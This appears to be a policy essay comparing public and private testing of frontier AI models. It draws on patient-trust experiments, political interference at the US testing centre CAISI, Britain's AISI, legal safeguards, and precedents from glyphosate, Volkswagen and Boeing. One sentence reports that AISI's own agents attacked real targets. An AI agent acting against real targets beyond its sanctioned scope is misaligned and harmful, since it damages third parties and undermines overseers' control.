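Medicine offers the closest experimental evidence, because patients already have to decide whether to rely on AI systems that someone else has checked. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic where an AI system would diagnose their rash from a photograph. Each person compared six pairs of visits, chose one from each pair and rated how much they would trust the diagnosis. The researchers randomly varied how well the AI performed, what data it was trained on, whether a clinician was present, and who had approved it. The approval could come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Mayo Clinic (a famous nonprofit hospital) or a local hospital.

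FDA approval made people 11 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. Certification by the Mayo Clinic had the same effect, with a margin of error of 1.4 points on the difference, and certification by a local hospital raised the likelihood by about eight points. Trust ratings followed much the same pattern. So approval by a government agency helped, but no more than approval by a respected private body.

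This result counts against the idea that people automatically find a public institution more believable, but it doesn't settle the question for AI testing. The FDA and the Mayo Clinic are both household names, while most people have probably never heard of CAISI or METR. The experiment may have measured the reputations of two particular organizations rather than the difference between public and private bodies. It also ran from 11 December 2024 to 1 January 2025, before Trump's second inauguration, so attitudes to the FDA may have changed since.

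In the experiment by Bracic and colleagues, performance affected people's choice of AI more than any certificate did. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose an AI that performed better than a specialist than one that performed worse than a general practitioner. But the researchers told participants how well each AI performed without saying who had measured it. Outside an experiment, patients have to learn how well a system performs from a tester, and the dispute is over whether they believe that tester.

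Another healthcare survey experiment, *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, measured people's intention to use an AI device separately from their trust in its results. Telling people that a regulator had approved the device multiplied the odds that they would intend to use it by 1.73, enough to raise a share of 50% to about 63%. It also reduced the number of people who had doubts or wanted a second opinion. Approval did not clearly raise trust in the device's results, but good performance and endorsement by experts did. Endorsement multiplied the odds of trust by 1.30, enough to raise a share of 50% to about 57%, though the true effect could have been close to zero. Official approval may work partly as permission to use something, so a tester that does not approve products, as most state institutes do not, may benefit less from its official status.

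Vague assurances seem to do very little to increase public trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI in government hardly changed people's trust or their support for the policy. Their existing trust in government and their privacy concerns predicted their answers better. A press release saying that an institute has examined a model responsibly may mostly persuade people who already trusted the institute.

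### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test the argument from belief directly by attributing the same report to different testers. Participants would first estimate the chance that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Each would then read a one-page summary of a test, attributed at random to the developer, a contractor paid by the developer, a university, a nonprofit, or a government institute. Half of the summaries would report serious danger and half would report none. Participants would then estimate the chance again and say whether they would use the model at work or support a delay to its release.

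The change between the two estimates would measure belief, which none of the surveys measures. Reporting both good and bad news matters because people can distrust either kind. A government might be more convincing than a company when it clears a model but no more convincing when it condemns one, since a company that condemns its own product speaks against its own interest.

Researchers would need about 1,600 people for each version of the summary to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, such as 50% of readers accepting a university's finding and 55% accepting the government's. Five testers and two findings make ten versions, so the study would need about 16,000 people, less than a third of the number YouGov surveyed for Anthropic. Measuring how the effect differs by party would take more people.

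Two additions would make the experiment much more informative. First, the researchers could tell a random half of participants that elected legislators can question the tester in public and cut its funding. If this increased belief in a nonprofit's findings as much as in a government institute's, people would be responding to accountability, which a law could impose on a private tester. If it made no difference for either, supporters of state testing could still argue that accountability matters morally, but not that it makes findings more convincing. Second, the researchers should repeat the experiment with the same wording after the presidency changes hands, to see whether belief in the government's report shifts from one party's supporters to the other's, as confidence in regulation did.

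A hospital's head of security, an insurer or a member of a legislative committee may act on a test result that most voters never hear about, and they know more about the testers than the public does. A smaller version of the experiment with these people instead of ordinary adults would be harder to run, because they are few and busy, but it would give better evidence of whether a government's warning would stop anyone from using a dangerous model.

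## Whether accountability to elected politicians protects a testing body

Voters control a government laboratory only through the politicians they elect, who appoint its head, fund it and tell it what to work on. Supporters of state testing regard this link as the source of the laboratory's legitimacy. But politicians can also use their powers to remove a director they dislike or hold back a report. News organisations reported in 2026 that the White House had done both to CAISI. No comparable episode involving AISI is publicly known.

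"Accountability to politicians" can mean control, as when a president orders an office to change course, but accountability as Bovens defines it also requires people to explain what they did to others who can question them. If a president controls a testing body without explaining himself, voters can't judge how he treats it. Whether answering to politicians protects the body therefore depends largely on how much legislators and the press can find out.

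### What happened to CAISI

CAISI never had a firm legal basis. It grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived under a new name. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, it was expected to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models. In May 2026 it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald.

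The problem became visible in April 2026, when the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI news site Transformer, attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. Burns's recent job at a company he would be testing was a real conflict of interest, but his career was already known when he was appointed.

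On 5 May CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. The notice disappeared from its website a few days later. Gold's August CNN report, *‘It feels like early COVID’*, cites unnamed sources who said the White House had asked for the deletion because the notice would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign. Officials also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and barred it from meetings between agencies.

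On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up the voluntary 30-day testing process. Under the order, the agencies develop a classified set of tests for cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the main technical decision, which is how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for telling the public. It also rules out using the process as a mandatory licence.

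A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. CAISI could keep testing and share its findings inside government.

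On 20 July its next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. The head of NIST, the standards agency that contains CAISI, became acting director and still held the post at the start of November.

The White House finished its framework for voluntary testing in August but did not publish it. CBS News (2026) found on 10 September that it was still secret.

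On 19 August, a day after the Census Bureau issued a disputed report on voting by noncitizens, the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy without announcing the change. The previous version, from January 2025, said that scientific findings must not be "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) compared the two versions and found that the new one omits this wording. The policy covers every agency in the department, including CAISI, but nothing suggests that CAISI was the target. *Science Agencies Pull 'Political Interference' Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation removed similar language.

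In the autumn the centre became CAISSI, and Trump chose four officials to lead a new White House "Super Intelligence Force". Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group has no statutory authority. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)).

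The executive order, the resignation and the policy change are on the public record. Accounts of the motive for removing Burns, the instruction to stop publishing and the informal reporting line come mainly from unnamed sources. But several news organisations published consistent reports, and the White House answered reporters' questions about them only in general terms. None of the reports alleges that anybody altered a test result. The evidence is that politicians reduced what the centre could tell the public, which is a serious form of politicized testing but different from falsifying scores.

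### What the centre still publishes

The centre published some research after the reported order, so the Associated Press was too broad when it wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". On 17 July, five weeks after the reported order, the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) judged the model probably the most capable open model at its release and about level overall with an OpenAI model from the previous December. The joint British and American report on Kimi K3 followed six days later.

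It has also kept publishing advice about methods. On 24 November, after the Associated Press story, it released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which gives guidance on measuring how much AI helps people complete a task. Public comments are due by 22 February 2027. Such guidance helps outsiders judge whether a test was sound, but only if they can see the results of some tests.

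So the centre has published findings about Chinese models and methods for anyone to use, while its findings about the American models that most Americans use stay inside government. The June order may not be the only cause. The Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators, points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either. Companies that volunteer unreleased models expect some confidentiality, whoever is president.

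### The administration's reasons

The administration had good reason to worry about security. In April Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A full report on how testers got such a model to attack a network could serve as instructions for criminals. The Journal linked the pause in publishing to fears that models like Mythos could assist cyberattacks or help develop biological weapons. The NSA also has expertise in foreign hacking that a civilian standards agency lacks. Some people in Washington defended the loose arrangements to CNN, saying fixed rules would soon be out of date.

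These reasons justify withholding attack methods, but they don't explain everything that officials withheld. The notice deleted in May listed companies that had agreed to tests, which is of little use to a hacker. CAISI publicly reported that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Anybody can download GLM-5.2, and its developer can't recall the copies. If those findings were safe to publish, a similar summary about a closed American model probably would be too, at least once the developer had fixed any urgent flaw.

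The security argument is weaker still because NIST lists "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks among the centre's duties. Unclassified results can still contain trade secrets or dangerous details, but officials can remove those and publish the rest.

### Closeness to the president

Some people think working closely with the White House could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Its distance from the president has reduced its influence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer reports that the evaluations made little difference to the decision, which cabinet members, presidential aides and business leaders were arguing over. An office that reports to one of those aides might at least get its findings read.

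Britain offers some support for this view. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer describes AISI as more influential across government than its American counterpart. AISI has worked with Britain's cyber security agency and contributed to regulators' work.

However, a testing body can be useful to a leader without being believable to the public. A presidential adviser may lose the president's confidence by contradicting him in public, which a public tester sometimes has to do. Leung's two jobs could conflict if AISI found a serious danger in a model that the prime minister had just praised. The American arrangement adds a second problem because it is informal. If the White House formally took over the centre, an order or a statute would establish who was in charge, and Congress would know whom to question. An informal request leaves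 the Commerce Department officially responsible for decisions that somebody else may be making.

The money would still have to come largely from Congress, because the president can't appropriate it himself. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would raise the centre's funding to $20 million. According to Transformer, legislators wanted more but were limited by a cap set by the committee that controls spending. The president's support could help persuade that committee to allow more.

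### Two letters from Congress

Two members of Congress, one from each party, objected to the silence. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. In the letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he accepted the administration's security aims and praised the NSA, but asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work and to publish the research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American researchers and companies, and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

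Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August, asking about tests for Chinese propaganda and requesting the "specific justifications" for the directors' departures, the deleted agreements and the block on publishing. He set a deadline of 1 September. In the letter, published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, he treated Fall's departure as a White House sacking, although the Commerce Department had called it a resignation from a temporary post.

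Accountability began here as it should, when journalists found out what officials had done and elected representatives asked for reasons. Budd's letter is particularly valuable because he had no partisan motive to embarrass Trump. A request from both parties would be hard to dismiss as an attempt to gain political advantage.

But nobody had to answer either letter, and it is unclear whether either man received a reply. Three weeks after Budd wrote, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, the kind of report he had asked for. It had finished the assessment on 8 July, and nothing shows that his letter affected the decision to release it. The testing framework was still secret when Khanna's deadline passed. A private answer to either letter would have informed one politician without telling voters why they could no longer read the centre's findings on American models.

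The outcome matters because Bovens's definition of accountability includes possible consequences. Congress could hold hearings, issue a subpoena or attach conditions to the Commerce Department's budget. A sympathetic senator can write a letter, but members of the minority party generally can't take these steps alone, so the president's own party has to be willing to act against him.

### AISI has few protections of its own

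AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff work for a minister. No act of Parliament created it, defines its duties or requires it to publish. Ministers could therefore merge it with another office or narrow its work without a change in the law. They already changed its priorities in February 2025, when the government renamed it and the department announced that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. At its launch, AISI had promised to test for bias, among other harms.

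That change shows how political direction differs from concealment. Ministers announced it, so voters who cared about bias could object, and anyone could see why AISI's later reports covered it so little. Supporters of the argument from right should accept that elected ministers may set such priorities, even when they choose badly. An order to suppress a finished report would leave voters unable to object.

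| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Founding statute | None | None |
| Legal right to test models | None | None |
| Results published since June 2026 | Chinese models | Chinese and American models |
| Reported political interference | Several episodes | None publicly known |

AISI has a better publishing record than CAISI. In July it compared the cyber abilities of open and closed models, in August it reported that its own agents had attacked real targets, and in December it reported that its hardest simulated network had failed against two OpenAI models. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses that AISI had discovered, but none that CAISI had. Developers therefore also publish some of AISI's findings,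 though they choose which ones.

Most of these publications don't show how AISI would fare in a conflict with ministers. A British minister loses little when an American model breaks into a simulated network, and may even welcome the evidence that AISI is needed. The August report is better evidence, because it embarrassed a government institute and came out within a week. But it concerned AISI's own conduct, so publishing it did not offend a company that ministers were courting.

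A harder case would be a finding that threatened an investment. Suppose AISI discovered a dangerous flaw in a company's new model a week before the company and the prime minister were due to announce a large data centre. The minister might ask AISI to wait until after the ceremony. AISI has no legal duty it could cite to refuse, and the law would not require the minister to disclose the request. The company could also threaten to withhold its next model, as Anthropic did with one in September 2026. Members of Parliament would probably find out only if somebody leaked the story.

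British civil servants do have general protections. Since 2010, the law has required the civil service to recruit on merit, and the civil service code requires officials to be objective and impartial. A minister who wanted to sack AISI's director after four days would normally need the cooperation of senior officials. But these protections depend partly on custom. In September 2022, Liz Truss's new government removed Tom Scholar, the Treasury's most senior official, within days of taking office.

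AISI is therefore better protected than CAISI by the institutions around it, but almost no law specifically protects it. Its good record is encouraging evidence about the officials and ministers who have run it so far. It is much weaker evidence of how a future minister with a strong reason to hide a result would behave, because no public evidence shows that AISI has faced one.

### What a founding statute would change

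A statute would make a testing body harder to abolish or redirect. Biden created the American institute through an executive order, which Trump could rescind on his own. If Congress had written the institute's duties into law, Trump would have needed another act of Congress to remove them. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing work into law and order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST.

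Some legislators have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense Department, partly because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. But each of these departments has its own interests. The Defense Department buys AI models and has been in court with Anthropic, so it would hardly be a neutral overseer of model testing.

A statute would do much less to protect the centre's staff and leadership. CISA has had a founding statute since 2018, and the administration still cut its staff deeply. The Census Bureau has even stronger written protections. A federal rule requires statistical agencies to produce data that is "impartial and free from undue influence", yet in August the bureau published an unsigned report by a team with ties to a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. Robert Santos, a former director of the bureau, told NPR that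 career experts had not taken part.

Critics can cite specific legal duties, and courts can sometimes enforce them. But these duties can't make a legislature defend an agency when most legislators would rather not.

### Limits on dismissal after Trump v. Slaughter

Lawmakers who want an agency to resist a president have often barred him from dismissing its leaders without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling covered only that commission, but it put much of the protection elsewhere in doubt because it overturned a 1935 precedent that had supported similar rules at dozens of other agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning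 that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anybody who exercises it must answer to him and be removable by him.

On the same day, the Court kept protections for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, citing the bank's distinct history. An AI testing body founded in 2023 can't make that argument.

The Court wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. The Federal Trade Commission writes binding rules and takes companies to court. A board that only tested models by agreement and published the results would do neither, so Congress might still be able to protect its members. But the Court declined to define the limits of executive power, and its broad language makes this argument weak.

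If this argument is right, American lawmakers face a trade-off between giving a tester power and protecting it from the president. A tester that can compel companies to hand over models, or keep a dangerous model off the market, is very likely exercising executive power, so the president could dismiss its leaders. A tester that relies on voluntary cooperation may be easier to protect. The argument from right is strongest for a body with power over releases, which is also the kind Congress would find hardest to protect.

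CAISI's director ranks below a commissioner, and the law on dismissing officials at that level is less settled. The Court did not decide whether the president can directly remove "inferior officers", who work under the head of a department, or whether Congress can still limit their dismissal. The answers may also affect ordinary civil servants.

Congress can still write rules about how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service mentions minimum attendance and supermajority votes, and says the Court has never questioned such general procedural rules. Suppose Congress created a five-member testing board, with no more than three members from one party, and required it to publish every result within 60 days unless four members voted to withhold it. Three allies of the president could not withhold a report by themselves. Even if he fired the other two members and left their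 seats empty, the remaining three couldn't reach four votes, so the board would have to publish the report.

A rule that required four votes to publish would have the opposite effect, because the president could keep every report secret by leaving two seats empty. Even under the better rule, he could fill the seats with people who belonged to the other party in name only, if the Senate confirmed them, or cut the staff until there were no results to publish.

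Britain has no comparable constitutional obstacle. Parliament could give AISI's head a fixed term and require a committee's consent to any dismissal. A government with a majority could later repeal those rules, but it would have to do so in public.

### A duty to publish

The Commerce Department's old integrity policy was still in force in June, when the reported order to stop publishing came. It banned suppression "for political purposes", but officials cited security, so they could argue that they were complying. Two months later the department deleted the ban. The department had been responsible for interpreting and enforcing a rule that limited its own leaders, and those leaders could rewrite it.

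A statutory duty would be harder to evade if it were specific. A legislature could require a tester to publish, within a set number of days, which model it tested, when, for which risks, by what general method and with what main result. An official who wanted to withhold something on security grounds would have to sign a statement and send the full report to a committee whose members had security clearance.

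The security exception to the duty to publish is the hardest part to get right. The duty will fail in the cases that matter most if a minister can invoke the exception without anyone checking, but testers may have to publish a working attack if the exception is too narrow. An inspector general or a committee with access to the full report could judge whether each deletion was necessary. Somebody also needs the power to go to court when a report never appears. Executive Order 14409, like most executive orders, expressly gives nobody an enforceable right.

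### Replication by people whom ministers can't dismiss

Outside replication protects a testing body differently, by making interference less useful. A president who suppresses one report gains little if three other groups are about to publish the same finding. Replication also helps honest officials, who can warn a minister that the finding will come out anyway.

Outsiders can repeat tests on open models such as GLM-5.2, so CAISI can't easily exaggerate or hide what those models can do. For closed models, testers need the developer's cooperation. Britain's AISI, whose director Trump can't sack, has had that cooperation for many American models, so the White House's order to CAISI did not remove all official findings about them from public view. Americans could still learn from AISI what OpenAI's models can do.

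This arrangement is useful but fragile. The British and American institutes share research and testing under an agreement, but American companies can stop giving the British institute access at any time. An American president who wanted to keep British findings private could put pressure on the companies or the British government. The arrangement would be more secure if several testers, answering to different bodies, had a legal right of access.

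### Why secret results can't support public trust

A test result can affect what people reasonably believe only if they would have heard something different had the result been different. Suppose a hospital is choosing among ten new models, two of which have a serious flaw, and a secret government test detects both. The hospital still has a one-in-five chance of picking a flawed model, because it hears nothing whether a model passes or fails. If the government published the results, the hospital could avoid the two flawed models.

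The government might instead persuade developers to fix the flaws before release. The hospital would then be safer, but it couldn't know that. The June order also leaves participation voluntary, and the Brennan Center notes that a developer could apparently release a model over the testers' objections. So the hospital can't infer from a model's release that the model passed, or even that anybody tested it.

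If officials may publish whichever results they like, silence about a model could mean that it failed, that testers are behind schedule, or that its developer has quarrelled with the president. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, expects secrecy to cause suspicion, since people may suspect favouritism when a company gets approval and revenge when officials restrict a model. The suspicion of revenge is easy to understand given the White House's quarrels with Anthropic.

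People can still trust a secret tester because of its reputation. Many Americans probably trust the NSA's technical skill without having read its reports. But their trust would be the same whether the agency's latest test was excellent or careless, so in O'Neill's terms they could not place it intelligently.

### What could partly replace publication

Londoño proposes publishing the rules and hiding only the dangerous details. The White House could disclose which models the process covers, what criteria it uses and which companies take part. Outside experts could then say whether the criteria made sense, and a customer could at least find out whether a model had gone through the process. The testers could describe the kinds of task but keep the questions secret.

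Legislators with security clearance could read the full reports. The intelligence committees of Congress already examine secret programmes on the public's behalf, and Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee does similar work. If senior members of both American parties said that a public summary was fair, voters would have better evidence than the administration's word. The members would need technical advisers of their own, because a politician can't tell from a table of scores whether the testers gave up too early.

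Delaying publication is another partial solution. A description of a software flaw becomes much less dangerous once the flaw is repaired. A tester could publish a short notice immediately and the full report six months later, unless a reviewer found that the report was still dangerous. This would work better for cyber tests than for biology tests, because a description of how to make a biological weapon doesn't become harmless with time.

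The tester could guard against quiet rewriting during the delay by publishing a cryptographic hash of its report on the day it finished. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but changing even one word produces a different hash. When the report came out, anyone could recalculate the hash to check that the text was the original. The tester would hash each section separately so that it could release some and withhold others. It would also add random characters to each section before hashing, to prevent anyone from confirming a guess about a short passage.

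This method costs almost nothing, and it makes suppression more obvious, since everybody would know that an unpublished report existed. But it can't show that the report was accurate. A second team, preferably one that answers to somebody else, would have to repeat some of the secret tests and announce whether it agreed. An American finding that AISI had confirmed would deserve more trust than one that only the NSA had seen, even if the public could read neither.

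## What other industries show about public, company and outside testing

AI testing is too new to show whose findings tend to be right or whose findings people accept, so both sides of the dispute use evidence from older industries. The nine auditing regimes that Stein and colleagues compared do not show whether the audits worked. Products that several bodies have examined provide better evidence, because outsiders can compare the results.

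Glyphosate, Volkswagen's diesel cars, the Boeing 737 MAX and American crash tests are four well-documented examples. Three are famous because of a scandal or a long dispute, so they cannot show how often each kind of tester fails. They are better evidence of how mistakes are discovered and who can then correct them.

### Glyphosate and a million signatures

In 2017 more than a million Europeans asked for something close to state testing of pesticides. They were worried about glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup.

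A company that wants to sell a pesticide ingredient in the EU has to pay for the safety studies, which make up most of the evidence that public officials judge. One or more member states assess the studies, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews that assessment with experts from the other countries, the European Commission proposes a decision, and member states vote on it.

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded later that year that it was unlikely to cause cancer, and in 2017 the European Chemicals Agency also found no grounds for calling it a carcinogen. A petition with 1,070,865 valid signatures asked for a ban on glyphosate, compulsory cuts in pesticide use, and approvals based only on published studies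 commissioned by public authorities.

The European Commission refused to ban glyphosate. Its *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative* (2017) attributes the scientific disagreement between IARC and the EU mainly to what each had examined. IARC used only published studies, and it looked at finished weedkillers as well as glyphosate itself. The EU assessed glyphosate alone, because national authorities assess the finished products, and it also used unpublished company studies. The Commission thought these studies gave the EU more evidence, but they came from companies that wanted the approval, and the public could not read them in full.

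The Commission kept company-funded studies mainly because it believed taxpayers should not pay to help a company bring a product to market. A single study can cost from several thousand to several million euros, and an application can contain several hundred studies. The Commission also wanted companies to keep the burden of proving their products safe. Critics feared that laboratories would try to please their clients, but the Commission replied that inspectors check the laboratories and that any laboratory caught manipulating results would lose its certification.

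Companies could still pay for the studies while public authorities choose the laboratories, much as the Gujarat experiment took the choice of auditor away from the factories. The Commission considered that option and said only that the number of studies might make it difficult. The inspections it pointed to can check that a laboratory recorded its results honestly, but they do not stop a company from commissioning three honest studies and submitting only the two with favorable results.

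### What the EU offered instead

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) closes much of that gap. A company must tell EFSA about every study it commissions to support an application, including which laboratory will do the work and when. Laboratories in the EU must report the same studies separately, so EFSA can compare the two lists. If the company leaves out a study without a good reason, its application is invalid. It can apply again with the missing study, but EFSA then waits six months before assessing whether the new application is valid.

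EFSA must also publish the studies once it accepts an application as valid, without waiting for anyone to ask. Companies can ask to keep some commercial details secret, such as how they make the product, if they show that disclosure would seriously harm them, but they cannot hide manufacturing details that matter for safety. After publishing the studies, EFSA asks the public whether other relevant research exists. When a company wants to renew an approval, outsiders can comment on the design of its new studies before it runs them.

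The provision for "verification studies" came closest to what the petitioners wanted. When there is serious controversy or the results conflict, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission new research at the EU's expense. The law reserves this for exceptional cases, and the Commission decides when to use it.

Access to the data behind pesticide studies lets rival scientists look for mistakes, which they could not do if the studies were secret. Greenpeace nevertheless dismissed the European Commission's transparency plans in 2017, arguing that access to data about toxic pesticides would not make the pesticides less dangerous.

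The law came too late to cover the renewal of glyphosate, the product that prompted it. The companies submitted their evidence in June 2020, according to EFSA's *Glyphosate*. The new rules applied only from 27 March 2021, according to the European Commission's page on what followed the petition, *Ban glyphosate and protect people and the environment from toxic pesticides*. The companies did put their files on their own website. France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden assessed the evidence in a report of about 11,000 pages, and in 2023 the Commission renewed the approval until December 2033.

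### Who was right about glyphosate

Neither company nor independent science has settled the dispute. In November 2025 a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found Roundup safe. Emails that came out in a lawsuit in 2017 indicated that employees of Monsanto, the company that developed Roundup, had written the paper for three outside scientists to sign, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says the paper's acknowledgements adequately described Monsanto's role. Readers who trusted the paper as independent work were mistaken about who had written it, and the journal took eight years to act after the emails became public. The retraction does not prove that glyphosate causes cancer.

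The Ramazzini Institute, a nonprofit in Bologna, exposed rats to glyphosate before birth through their mothers, then in their drinking water for two years. Its 2025 study reported more tumours of several types, some at doses that EU regulators consider safe. *Animal study on glyphosate and cancer* (2025), from Germany's state risk institute, BfR, called for a detailed analysis. Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* reports that the European Chemicals Agency's expert committee considered the study in September 2026 and kept its earlier view. The agency promised to publish a full explanation within a few months.

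American government scientists disagree about whether glyphosate is linked to cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says it is not, but in November 2026 researchers at the National Institutes of Health released three analyses that found a link, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026). Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, replied that the documents contained no new data and noted that the institutes belong to a department led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has spent years arguing that glyphosate is dangerous. In December, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) still described researchers as divided.

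Most regulators, including those in Canada, Japan and Australia, agree with the EU. Their agreement is evidence for the EU's conclusion, but it is weaker evidence if they relied on many of the same company studies. The Ramazzini Institute's result could also be wrong, even though the institute is independent of Monsanto. Until scientists resolve the question, we cannot use glyphosate to judge which kind of tester is more accurate.

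The EU wrote in the regulation that openness would give EFSA greater legitimacy in the eyes of the public. The 2023 renewal of glyphosate's approval is a poor test of whether the new rules raise trust, because the companies applied before the rules took effect. Some campaigners are unconvinced. Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate* (2026) calls the renewal scandalous. The French group has gone to court to overturn it and was still waiting for a ruling at the end of October 2026, but people who sue a regulator are not typical of the public.

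### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

At the time of the Volkswagen diesel scandal, carmakers in the United States ran most of the official emissions tests themselves and sent the results to the EPA, which repeated some of them. In these laboratory tests, cars ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit funded mostly by foundations, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road. The council expected diesels sold in the United States to do well and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The researchers drove three cars fitted with portable instruments. A BMW stayed near or below the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, in most kinds of driving. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although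 both models had passed the official test.

Government had helped make this discovery possible. California's air regulator let the team use its laboratory for comparison tests, and the university had gained much of its experience with portable equipment after 1998, when the US government caught truck engine makers in a similar deception.

The study, published in May 2014, showed that the cars polluted too much but not why. When the EPA and California's regulator asked Volkswagen to explain, the company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled the cars for a software update. California's engineers then tested repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. The regulators told Volkswagen they would not approve its 2016 diesels for sale until it gave a proper explanation.

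In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software could recognise the official emissions test, using clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States, where the scandal cost it more than $20 billion.

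A government laboratory that repeated the official test exactly would have got the same reassuring result as Volkswagen. The researchers succeeded because they used a different method that the software was not designed to fool. But they could not make the company explain itself. Volkswagen resisted their findings for more than a year, and the threat of losing the right to sell its new diesels did more than the evidence to make it accept them.

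Europe had similar evidence earlier and did less with it. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre published measurements showing that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. National authorities approved the cars, often after tests by laboratories that the carmaker had chosen and paid, and did not discover what Volkswagen was doing. In 2017 a European Parliament inquiry criticised the Commission and national governments for not acting on the discrepancy. The research centre's public ownership did not help much because nobody acted on its findings. The EU has since added road tests and given the Commission power to check cars itself and fine carmakers.

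The scandal damaged trust in companies that had not been accused. The economist Rüdiger Bachmann and his co-authors found that it also reduced other German carmakers' sales in the United States. Sales reflect what buyers thought of the carmakers, but they are not evidence of whether buyers would have believed the university before Volkswagen confessed.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify the design of a new airliner, but the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it chose and paid the employees who represented the FAA. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of them. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

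The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set off the software on flights from Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development, but not everyone at the agency who needed to know about the change had been told. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

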